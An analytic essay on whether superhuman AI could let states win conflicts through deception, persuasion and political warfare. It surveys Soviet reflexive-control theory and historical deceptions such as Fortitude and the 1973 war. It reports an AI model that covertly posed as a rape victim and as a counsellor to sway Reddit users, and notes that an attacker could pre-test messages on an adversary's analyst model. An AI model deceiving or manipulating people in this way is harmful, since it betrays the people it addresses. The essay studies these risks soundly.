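# Superhuman AI for strategic deception, persuasion and political warfare between states

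## What it would mean to win a conflict without fighting

States compete by many means other than battle. They broadcast to each other's citizens, pay parties and newspapers abroad, forge documents and feed false information to rival governments. These methods usually accompany diplomacy or war. A more ambitious aim is to settle a dispute by these methods alone, so that a rival gives up territory, leaves an alliance or changes its government without major fighting. Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist, ranked subduing an enemy without fighting above winning every battle. The aim is still current in China's armed forces, whose doctrine of "three warfares" covers the contest for public opinion, psychological pressure on an opponent, and the use of law to justify one's own side and constrain the other.

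Progress in AI has raised the question of whether such methods could become decisive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a single country whose military owned a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems as able as the most capable people, while its rivals had nothing comparable. The rivals would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice at war with humans. Amodei added that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. If so, a state with superior influence could get around the nuclear deterrence that now keeps great powers from attacking one another. Amodei concedes that this may not be feasible, but considers the danger too serious to gamble on.

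### The basic terms

The usual starting point for "political warfare" is George Kennan's *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* of 4 May 1948, written when he was chief planner at the US State Department. It defines the term as the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war" to achieve the nation's aims. Some of those means are open, such as Kennan's example of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of economic aid to Western Europe. Others are covert, such as support for friendly groups abroad, propaganda that hides its origin, and encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states.

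Kennan wanted a directorate for the covert side of political warfare, hidden inside the secretariat of the National Security Council. In *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*, the historian Sarah-Jane Corke argues that he got much of what he wanted, and that he played a crucial role both in the directive that set up an office for such work and in the growth of covert operations up to 1950.

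Measures "short of war" could still include physical attacks. One of Kennan's proposed projects included American sabotage of Near Eastern oil installations that the Soviet Union was about to capture. Because political warfare covers so many methods, it is hard to tell which ones account for its successes. When it has worked, money and threats have often accompanied the propaganda. An AI that is good with words and plans would improve only some of these methods.

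Subversion is narrower than political warfare. In *Subversion*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes it as secretly exploiting an adversary's own systems and turning them against the adversary. In *A Measure Short of War*, their 2025 history of subversion among great powers, Kastner and Wohlforth emphasize interference in a rival's domestic politics and, as Herman notes in a review, distinguish subversion from espionage and sabotage. Kennan's memorandum contains an example. He passed on reports that communists were planning to disrupt the Marshall Plan through labour disturbances in France. French workers with grievances of their own would then have served Soviet policy. The Marshall Plan itself was political warfare by Kennan's definition, but it was not subversion because Washington ran it openly.

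Strategic deception means giving an enemy's leaders a false belief that leads them to make a decision that harms them. In 1944 the Allies led German commanders to expect the main invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais, and Germany kept forces waiting there while the Allies landed in Normandy. The definition includes the harmful decision because the deceiver gains nothing if the leaders believe the lie but it doesn't affect their decisions. Unlike a subverter, who wants a rival's institutions to malfunction, a deceiver wants them to carry out a mistaken order promptly and well.

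Persuasion is changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether honest or not. For example, a government might publish accurate casualty figures in its enemy's language to convince the enemy's citizens that a war is going badly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. In one case, researchers in Zurich secretly used an AI model to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum, and the model posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort by a state or its agents to change what people in another country believe or do, using true material, false material or both.

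Writers on AI define persuasion differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The essayist Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, uses the word much more broadly, to include deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies (Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*), so a system could be outstanding at persuasion in Simon's sense but mediocre in Linch's.

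Honest methods of persuasion can also be dangerous. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that benefits both sides and show them the evidence for it. An AI that was far better than people at finding such actions would be superhumanly persuasive without lying. Between states, this looks like ordinary diplomacy, and it is limited because some disputes, such as two claims to the same territory, may offer few actions that benefit both sides.

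### The claim as a chain of conditions

For AI to win a conflict without fighting, six things have to be true.

1. An AI is better than people at influencing others.
2. It reaches the right people.
3. Those people change what they believe or do.
4. The change alters a political decision.
5. That decision settles the conflict.
6. The defender fails to stop it.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 0.8 probability of holding if the earlier ones do. The probability that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. An attacker's overall chance of success could be higher, because the attacker can try more than once. An AI able enough to satisfy the first condition might also be good at choosing channels, timing a message and avoiding detection, which would raise several of the probabilities together.

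Evidence on AI's persuasive skill comes mostly from experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that leading AI systems beat expert humans at persuasion in conversation, but their participants had agreed to have the conversation. The psychologist William McGuire divided the processing of a persuasive message into twelve steps. According to The Communication Initiative, the earliest are exposure to the message and attention to it, which researchers secure in advance when they recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

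A state or campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Karthik Tadepalli, who doubts that AI persuasion has had much effect so far, reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

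A message's effect is multiplied by its reach, the share of the intended audience that receives it, and by its persistence, the share of the immediate change in attitude that remains after weeks or months. If a conversation moves people by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, reaches 2% of an electorate, and half of the change lasts, average opinion moves by 10 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. Field experiments on real campaigns are the best guide to these quantities, since they measure persuasion among people who did not seek out the message.

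Whether a change in opinion alters a decision depends on institutions. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by two percentage points. That changes the winner only if the leading candidate would otherwise have won by less than two points, and the result matters to the foreign power only if the new winner acts differently on the issue in dispute. The useful evidence on this comes from history and studies of real foreign campaigns. History is also the main guide to whether a changed decision ends a conflict. A new government can reverse its predecessor's concession, or the public can discover the interference and harden its position. Maschmeyer argues that subverters face a three-way trade-off between speed, intensity and control, and that in most circumstances subversion is too slow, too weak or too volatile to have strategic value.

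*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories in battle, because competition forces armies to respond to one another. The argument applies only partly to political warfare, because a public or a cabinet may not know it is under covert influence, whereas an army usually knows when it is under attack.

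The defender can break the chain at any point, by closing a channel, exposing a forgery, warning voters or refusing to honour a decision obtained by fraud, though it may not be able to do so against a much more capable AI. Amodei thinks defences against AI propaganda would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so the outcome would depend on the balance of AI power between states. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, gives several reasons why such models might make little difference, one of which is that material produced for the two sides of an argument could cancel out. That would require both sides to have the models and to reach the same people.

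### Publics and leaders as targets

An attacker may target a public of millions, whose votes, protests or willingness to fight constrain its government. Or it may target the few people who can decide the matter themselves, such as a head of government, a few ministers and the senior generals. Results from studying one group are poor evidence about the other.

Someone who needs to move a close electorate by one percentage point doesn't care which voters change their minds, and it matters little if the rest are unmoved. Persuading a leader helps the attacker only if it changes what the leader decides. If a president becomes 10 points less sure about defending an ally but defends it anyway, the attacker gains nothing. But changing one leader's decision may be enough, particularly in a state where one person decides and public opinion has little influence.

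Heads of government are also harder to study than members of the public. An experimenter can randomly assign thousands of volunteers to talk to a chatbot or not, then compare the groups, but nobody can do this with heads of government. Researchers have to rely on a modest number of historical cases, and historians are more likely to have studied deceptions that changed the course of a war than ones the target ignored.

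Volunteers also differ from leaders. Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up for these studies do not hold their views very strongly, and points out that they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A head of government has staff to check a claim, intelligence services to contradict it, and good reason to distrust anything from a rival. This suggests that leaders are harder to persuade than laboratory results imply. But an attacker can study one leader for years and work through the few advisers and reports that leader relies on. Simon describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which fitting arguments to each person's attitudes and demographic group added little. Tailoring might still work against one well-documented individual, because an attacker could know far more about that person than an age bracket and a few survey answers.

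Small groups can also be vulnerable in ways that attitude surveys don't measure. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the example of generals who each come to believe that all the others support a coup. They may then all support it because of that belief, even though none has changed his opinion of the government. Amodei mentions another small target, the operators of nuclear weapons infrastructure. A campaign against them could matter a great deal without affecting opinion polls.

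### How good is "superhuman"?

In an October 2026 essay for Forethought, Linch sorted persuasive ability into four tiers, which he called crude. The lowest is the median human, followed by the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating. The third is the human peak, such as Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics. The highest is superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the human peak in several important respects. In a later essay, Linch says to picture a substantially better Zhou Enlai; superhuman persuasion need not resemble hypnosis. Linch's best guess is that present systems fall between the two lowest tiers, if persuasion is defined broadly.

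From here on, "superhuman" means influencing people clearly better than the best human persuaders do across many real settings. A system that beats expert debaters in a short text conversation does not yet meet this standard, because one kind of test cannot establish it. States have employed persuaders at the human peak before, including Zhou and Kissinger, and still had to fight. To win a conflict without fighting, AI must therefore either go well beyond that peak or rely on numbers. A foreign ministry might run a million copies of a system that negotiates as well as a competent diplomat, far more than the number of diplomats it could hire.

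*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. Bostrom's bar is higher still, because he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*. In a review quoted in the summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. That question also applies to Amodei's war between humans and mice.

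In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Among the doubters, Simon accepts the laboratory results but considers persuasiveness the easy part, and sees getting attention and changing settled opinions as the real obstacles. Tadepalli concludes that success in studies has not carried over to elections and foreign influence operations. All three could be right, because Altman was predicting AI's skill at persuasion, while Simon and Tadepalli are writing about its reach and effect.

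## Reflexive control: the theory of steering an opponent's decisions

The Soviet theory of reflexive control is the best-developed theory of how to steer the decisions of a rival's leaders. Reflexive control means giving an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent freely makes a decision the sender picked in advance. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, devised the theory in the early 1960s. He wanted to turn deception into a calculation, so his work is relevant to what an AI strategist could do.

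*The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986) traces the idea to a computing centre of the Soviet defence ministry, where Lefebvre's colleagues were using game theory to automate military decisions. In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a system with one unit to simulate one's own decisions, a second to simulate the adversary's, and a third to choose. Critics objected that a sound decision must guarantee a result whatever the adversary does. Lefebvre replied that the adversary also decides using information about the terrain and the forces on each side. Shaping that information could therefore lead the adversary to a decision that looked optimal but served the other side.

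### Pictures of pictures

In Lefebvre's notation, T is the situation, Tx is side X's view of it, and Ty is side Y's view. Txy is Y's view of X's view, and Txyx is X's view of Txy. The last letter names the side holding the view. When each side has a view of the situation and of the other's view, the conflict is the sum T + Tx + Ty + Txy + Tyx. In the simplest kind of reflexive control, X chooses the view it wants Y to hold, a version of Tyx, and then makes it Y's actual view, Ty.

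An invented example shows how X can change Y's choice without deceiving Y about the situation. X is about to attack across a river, by either a northern bridge or a southern ford, and Y has one reserve division to place at one of the crossings. Y will hold the river with probability 0.8 if the reserve meets the attack and 0.3 if it doesn't. The bridge is the shorter route, so X will use it unless X thinks it is too weak for tanks. The bridge is strong, and both sides know it. Y thinks X probably knows, and so puts the chance of an attack over the bridge at 0.8. Y therefore expects to hold the river with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 with the reserve at the bridge and 0.40 with it at the ford, so Y places it at the bridge.

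X now lets Y intercept a false report in which X's own engineers warn that the bridge would collapse under tanks. Y knows that the report is wrong about the bridge, but concludes that X probably believes it, and lowers its estimate of the chance of an attack there to 0.4. Y now expects a 0.50 chance of holding with the reserve at the bridge and 0.60 with it at the ford, so it moves the reserve to the ford. X attacks over the bridge, and Y's actual chance of holding has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. X altered only Txy, so Y was still right about the bridge and reasoned correctly from what it believed.

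*Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) gives a modern version of this mathematics, with the letters in the opposite order. It calls a player who exists only in another player's mind a "phantom agent". In the example, Y sends its reserve to meet a phantom X that thinks the bridge is weak.

The trick can misfire if Y realises that X planted the report, because Y then learns that X wants the reserve away from the bridge, and so where the attack will come. The Russian naval officer F. Chausov proposed measuring this kind of risk as the gap between the result a plan guarantees whatever the enemy does and the result it achieves if the enemy behaves as expected. X's attack over the bridge succeeds 20% of the time at worst and 70% of the time if Y believes the report, a gap of 50 points. Lefebvre's critics had wanted decisions to depend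 only on the guaranteed result.

X could also plan for a suspicious Y. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) summarises articles by Colonel S. Leonenko, who counted such steps as degrees. A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has degree zero, a side that models its opponent as having degree zero has degree one, and so on. On this view, the side with the higher degree is more likely to win. But a side gains only by being one step ahead of where its opponent actually is. Suppose X plants a clumsy report that it will attack at the ford, expecting Y to see through it, and then attacks there. If Y believes the report, its reserve will be waiting. Since the mid-1990s, behavioural economists have built similar models, in which each player responds to opponents who reason one step less. Novikov and colleagues note that these models usually stop at the second step.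 If people rarely reason further, an AI that could follow twenty steps would gain little from the extra depth. It would gain more from judging correctly how many steps a particular opponent takes.

### The levers

Lefebvre held that a controller could feed an opponent a false picture of the situation, a goal, a method of deciding or even a finished decision. Major General M. D. Ionov, who wrote about the theory for Soviet and Russian officers, added that a controller could also influence how much time the opponent had to decide.

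Ionov suggested distorting the opponent's picture of the situation by building mock installations, appearing weak where one is strong, or "losing" important documents. A commander can change a surrounded enemy's goal by leaving it a way out, so that it tries to escape instead of fighting on. Publishing a distorted version of one's own doctrine affects how the enemy makes decisions, because the enemy will then apply the wrong rules when predicting one's moves. An unexpected attack gives the enemy less time to decide. Information about a similar past conflict can also shorten that time if it tempts the enemy into a hasty decision by analogy.

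For Ionov, reflexive control also included ultimatums, threats of sanctions, shows of force and even deliberate cruelty to civilians and prisoners. These are forms of coercion, and the victim usually knows who is behind them. So disinformation is only one part of reflexive control, as Martínez Pontijas emphasises in *Control reflexivo* (2020).

The fullest list comes from Colonel S. A. Komov, who in 1997 renamed the approach "intellectual" methods of information warfare. As Thomas gives it, the list covers:

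- Distraction: create a real or imaginary threat to a vital place, such as a flank, while the enemy is still preparing.
- Overload: send the enemy too many messages, or contradictory ones.
- Paralysis: make the enemy perceive a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot.
- Exhaustion: draw the enemy into useless operations, so that it enters combat with fewer resources.
- Deception: get the enemy to shift forces to a threatened region before the fighting starts.
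- Division: convince the enemy that it must act against the interests of its own coalition.
- Pacification: pass off preparations for an attack as routine training.
- Deterrence: appear insurmountably superior.
- Provocation: get the enemy to take an action that benefits you.
- Suggestion: offer information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically.
- Pressure: spread information that discredits a government among its own people.

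Few of these techniques need Lefebvre's nested pictures. Overload works even on an enemy that does not model its opponent's thinking, and pressure is aimed at a public.

### How the military took it up

According to Lefebvre, the subject became secret soon after a KGB officer named Panov wrote a classified report on Lefebvre's work in 1968. In a 1976 book, two senior officers, V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, presented reflexive control as useful in diplomacy and administration as well as war. Chotikul found that Soviet officers treated it as a well-known topic. Thomas, however, reports that when Ionov began writing in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term and few people wanted to listen, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead.

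Russian officers discussed the theory openly in the 1990s. Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, considered reflexive control more important than traditional firepower for achieving military objectives. A journal devoted to the subject appeared in 2001, and its editorial council included a senior official of the Russian Security Council. According to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Reflexive Control*, the term appears in documents of the Russian General Staff, and the defence ministry's journal *Military Thought* has applied the idea to naval combat. Russian officers clearly take the theory seriously, but their interest is not evidence that it works.

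### Does it add anything to ordinary deception?

Much of reflexive control does not differ from ordinary deception. Kamphuis (2018), in *Reflexive Control*, considers it a refinement of *maskirovka*, the Russian practice of military concealment and deception. He writes that both work only if the story looks plausible to the enemy and fits the enemy's assumptions, a condition any planner of a deception would accept. The American analyst Clifford Reid distilled ten mechanisms of reflexive control from Soviet writings, and Thomas notes that the first seven are essentially deception. One of those seven is a feint like a basketball player's. The other three mechanisms are control of a two-sided conflict by a third party, control of an opponent who is attempting reflexive control, and control of an opponent who relies on game theory.

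The mathematics is more distinctive, but it overlaps heavily with Western game theory. If all the players share the same beliefs, and know that they do, the solution proposed by Novikov and colleagues is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The nested terms, which represent beliefs about other players' beliefs, matter only when the players' beliefs differ.

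In *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory*, Lefebvre (1998) claimed that his theory was built to predict the choices people actually make, whereas classical game theory identifies the best ones. If it succeeded, it would be more than a checklist for deceivers. But the step-by-step models from behavioural economics have the same aim, and researchers have compared those models with people's behaviour in experiments. Chotikul mentions Soviet experiments that "proved" the value of Lefebvre's ideas, but doesn't give their design or results.

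de Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, makes a more modest case, that the concept could give structure to the analysis of strategic behaviour. This seems about right. The notation forces a planner to write down whose belief is supposed to change, and the river example would be hard to follow without it. It does not tell the planner how far an intercepted report will move Y's estimate, and the whole scheme depends on that number.

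### Has it ever worked as designed?

Thomas's most detailed example of successful reflexive control is from October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building in Moscow. The security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post. Then they broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out onto the balcony and urged the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

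Thomas heard this from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, and writes that the military "reputedly" used reflexive control. The story does not show that the two men acted because of the broadcast. They had a large crowd of supporters outside, and a television station is an obvious target in an uprising. It is also unclear why fear of an imminent assault would lead them to send their supporters away.

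His other main example is the Soviet practice of parading fake intercontinental missiles in front of foreign attachés and planting supporting evidence for Western intelligence to find. The Soviets had a good model of their audience, since they knew that attachés attended the parades and reported what they saw in detail. According to Thomas, one aim was to make foreign scientists waste years copying technology that did not exist, but he does not show that any did. A rival that overestimates a state's missiles may also respond by building more of its own.

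Convincing evidence would include a plan, written beforehand, that named the intended decision, and the opponent's records showing that the planted information led to it. Historians have records from both sides for Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings, but its planners worked two decades before Lefebvre developed the theory.

Without such records, analysts can easily read the theory into events afterwards. OTH Journal (2017), an American military outlet, found reflexive control in Nathanael Greene's decision to split his army during the American Revolutionary War and in Ulysses Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign. The article defines the concept as forcing an opponent into decisions that work against its own success, and by that standard almost every winning general has practised it. Commentators have also applied the label to Vladimir Putin's assurance to French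 president Emmanuel Macron that he had no plan to attack Kyiv, which was a plain lie. De Kievit (2023) has used the theory to analyse the wider Russo-Ukrainian war.

Some Russians likewise regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. A Russian colonel, Andrei Demurenko, called the 1995 shelling of a Sarajevo market an excellent example of reflexive control, arguing that someone had staged the incident to mislead decision-makers. The UN war crimes tribunal later found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell.

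Defenders of the concept can fairly answer part of this charge. Soviet and Russian officers have been writing about the theory for half a century, so Western analysts did not invent it, and a successful operation would leave few public traces. Chotikul adds that even if reflexive control never becomes a science, it trains its users to study an opponent and think through countermoves. That is a good reason to expect Russia to attempt such operations, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed.

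Chotikul also weakens her own case. She concedes that she cannot prove her main hypotheses, then warns that friendly Soviet behaviour should not reassure anyone, because appearing harmless is probably the main element of reflexive control. If both hostile and friendly behaviour count as signs of reflexive control, no observation could count against it. She also repeats Lefebvre's view that American society had a degree of reflection of zero and Soviet society a degree of one, but reports no measurement to support it. On present evidence, reflexive control is a real doctrine and planning habit, but nobody has shown that it is a capability beyond skilful deception.

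### What it requires, and what AI could supply

A user of reflexive control needs an accurate model of the opponent. The controller looks for the weak link in what Leonenko called the "filter", the set of concepts, knowledge and experience with which a commander separates useful information from useless. The Ukrainian researchers Groza, Somov and colleagues (2017) tried to automate the planning. In *Formalization of Actions on Reflexive Control When Considering Conflicting Systems*, they proposed storing rules in a knowledge base, such as how hiding an object or building a decoy changes what the enemy knows. The planner can then search for actions that produce the desired ignorance or error. But they point out that the enemy's real view is unknown to the planner, so every entry about the enemy's knowledge is only an estimate and may be wrong.

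AI could improve that estimate by reading everything an opponent has said and done, and one way to try this is to model individual leaders. It could not read a belief the opponent never expressed. A coalition would be even harder to read because, as Ionov noted, its stability depends on conditions in each member state.

The user must also control some of what the opponent sees. In the river example, X has to know which of its channels Y is listening to. AI could write the false engineers' report, along with hundreds of consistent supporting documents, far faster than a human staff. But getting them to the right officer requires spies, compromised networks or knowledge of the enemy's own spying. Ionov warned that better reconnaissance makes false information easier to expose, and AI would help the defender check one source against another. Leonenko saw that computers could detect a trick by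 processing data quickly and accurately, but could also miss one that human intuition would catch.

His second point has become more important now that language models can read and summarise reports. If a government's analysts rely on such a model, it becomes part of their filter. An attacker with a copy of the model can test messages on it beforehand, which is impossible with a human general. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) cites Bhargava and colleagues, who showed that short prompts can precisely control the output of a given language model. It also discusses Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero's developers warned that such an agent "may learn to nudge its conversational partner" towards an objective.

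Finally, the user needs feedback to know whether the deception has worked. Chotikul reports that the Soviets considered feedback useful but not essential, and were willing to omit it where it was too difficult or expensive to arrange. Omitting it is risky. With feedback, X can see whether Y's reserve moves, and call off the attack if it does not. AI could speed up this check by analysing satellite images and intercepted messages. But even if the reserve moves to the ford, Y may have seen through the report and plan to return the reserve to the bridge overnight.

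## What deceiving enemy leaders has achieved in war

Ordinary military deception has a much better record than reflexive control. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, searched 16 wars and collected all 68 cases he knew of between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or strategic deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He counted deception whenever one side acted to mislead the other, and surprise whenever the victim failed to predict the attack, so a case could involve one without the other.

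Deception occurred in 57 of the 68 cases and surprise in 61. Whaley's main table omits the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which he added late. Of the 67 cases in the table, 49 had both deception and surprise, 11 had surprise alone and 7 had deception alone, so seven out of eight strategic deceptions coincided with surprise. He also studied 47 smaller, tactical operations and 53 that involved neither deception nor surprise. Across all 167 operations, 74 of the 84 with deception achieved surprise (88%), compared with 30 of the 83 without deception (36%).

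The side that achieved surprise also did better in casualties, which include prisoners. These are Whaley's averages after he removed the most extreme tenth of cases:

| Type of operation | Number | Enemy casualties for each one of the initiator's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of deception. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley recalls that only six cases came to him already labelled as deception. Partway through the research, he began looking closely for hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He would not have searched this way for deceptions that surprised nobody, so he probably missed many failures. He also treated lopsided casualties as a clue to deception, which makes the link between deception and lopsided casualties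 partly circular. Some of the apparent benefit may also arise because armies organised enough to run a deception are better at fighting.

In every case, the victim had received some fairly specific warning, a finding that depends less on how he searched. Secrecy was never complete, and the victims misinterpreted the information they had.

### Confusing an enemy and misleading one

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes two kinds of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception presents so many plausible threats that the enemy delays a decision or spreads its forces thinly. Misleading deception makes one wrong possibility so convincing that the enemy commits its forces to it. A US Army manual still uses this distinction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*.

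Each additional threat adds less to the enemy's chance of error. An enemy that sees *n* equally likely targets and guesses among them will be wrong with probability 1 − 1/*n*. A second plausible target raises that probability from 0 to 0.5, and a third raises it to 0.67. Going from three targets to nine raises it only to 0.89, and Whaley estimates that this at least triples the work of planning, signalling and camouflage. A misleading deception can do better with a single false target, because the enemy no longer thinks it is guessing and may become Whaley's ideal victim, who is "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

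Germany came close to that ideal in 1941. It passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and exploited Stalin's belief that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Daniel and Herbig think such cases are rare, because prudent commanders keep something back for other possibilities. A deception meant to mislead the enemy may still confuse them if it only partly works.

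### Fortitude, 1944

Operation Fortitude had to keep German divisions at the Pas-de-Calais even after the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. Hitler already considered the Pas-de-Calais the most likely landing place, according to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, the British security service. The Allies invented an army to land there, the First US Army Group, with 11 divisions and 150,000 men supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. They supported the story with false radio traffic.

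Double agents reported on this army to Germany. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents. They had spent two years earning German confidence, partly with true reports that came too late to be useful. One of Garbo's letters, which described a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, arrived only after the Allies had landed in North Africa in November 1942. His German controllers regretted the delay and called his reports "magnificent".

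On 8 June 1944, the German high command authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to move towards Normandy, according to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo*. The next day Garbo sent a message saying that he had consulted his agents, that Patton's army group had not moved, and that Normandy was a diversion for the coming assault on the Pas-de-Calais. The Germans believed him and kept most of the force where it was.

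The Allies could check that the lie was working because they were decrypting German messages. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes one such message, in which Garbo's handler passed Garbo's report to the high command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* says that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports.

Accounts differ on how long the deception kept German forces near Calais. Daniel and Herbig write that powerful forces stayed there for six weeks after the landings. MI5 says 19 infantry and two armoured divisions were there throughout July and August. The early weeks mattered most, because the Allies began their breakout from Normandy on 25 July.

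It is harder to tell how much Fortitude contributed to the victory. Some of those divisions might have stayed anyway, since Hitler already expected an attack at Calais and had flying-bomb sites there to protect. Allied bombing of railways and bridges would have slowed any that left, and some historians think the landings would have succeeded without the deception. The best evidence that it helped is the order of 8 June. The German command had started to move its reserves, then changed its mind after a planted message, though other reports may have contributed.

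### The attack on Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli analysts knew almost the whole Arab war plan by the middle of that year. They knew two Egyptian armies would cross the Suez Canal and advance about ten kilometres. But they did not believe the Arabs seriously intended to go to war.

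The analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft and missiles to offset Israeli air power, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions the *konzepzia*, or "conception". Egypt could therefore leave its army in view, as long as it offered harmless explanations for what Israel saw. It presented the build-up at the canal as an annual exercise and let officers apply for leave to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. It had also repeatedly called up and released reservists during the year. When others feared an attack that spring, Israeli military intelligence had correctly predicted that none would come, which made its next reassurance more credible. Israel depended heavily on reservists, but it ordered a full mobilisation only on the morning of the attack.

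Whaley had noticed the same pattern in earlier wars. False alarms preceded 17 of 102 operations that achieved surprise, but only 3 of 61 that did not. In at least five of the 17, the early warnings had been accurate and the attacker had postponed the operation.

Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) credits Egypt and Syria with successful deception at the strategic and tactical levels. Daniel and Herbig are more cautious, and ask whether the Israelis would have held to their mistake without any planted signs of calm. Accounts of the surprise may also give the conception too much weight. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces that explanation to the commission of inquiry set up after the war, and points out that planners need working assumptions. Israel's assumptions had led it to the right conclusion in the spring.

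### What the successful deceivers had

In 1941, 1944 and 1973 the deceivers confirmed what their victims already believed. Richards Heuer, in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, argues that people favour their initial hypothesis even when they suspect deception, so a lie that fits it is extremely hard to reject. The same volume cites a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, such as captured plans, half of them genuine and half planted. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine finds as too good to be true.

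However, historians may overrate deceptions that confirm what the victim already thinks. The victim might have made the same mistake anyway, yet the deceiver gets credit for all of it. Changing an enemy's mind is harder, but when it works, it is clearer that the deception caused the mistake.

Controlling what the enemy sees also seems to matter more than inventing a clever story. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* examines six operations and lists seven reasons for Allied success, including control of all the key channels of information and excellent intelligence on German reactions. Six operations by one side in one war cannot show how deceivers fare without those advantages, but Garbo's early career supports the point about controlling information. Before he had ever visited Britain, he reported from Lisbon that men in Glasgow would "do anything for a litre of wine". The mistake did no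 harm because his German readers knew no more about Glasgow than he did.

Control of several channels also lets a deceiver fake confirmation. An Allied planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only when a second source supports the first. Garbo's imaginary sub-agents made one source look like many. Suppose a German analyst thinks Calais and Normandy equally likely, and receives four reports, each twice as likely to appear if the target is Calais. If the four sources are independent, the odds on Calais rise to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If all four reports repeat one source, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. If the British wrote all four, the reports are no evidence of the target and the odds stay even.

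### Surprise did not replace fighting

Fortitude gave the Allies time, but their army still had to fight its way across France. In 1973 surprise let the Egyptian army cross the canal, but Israel halted the advance and had troops on the canal's western side by the ceasefire. Egypt recovered the Sinai through a peace treaty in 1979, after the war had killed thousands on both sides. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor were among the greatest surprises in Whaley's collection, but both countries lost the war.

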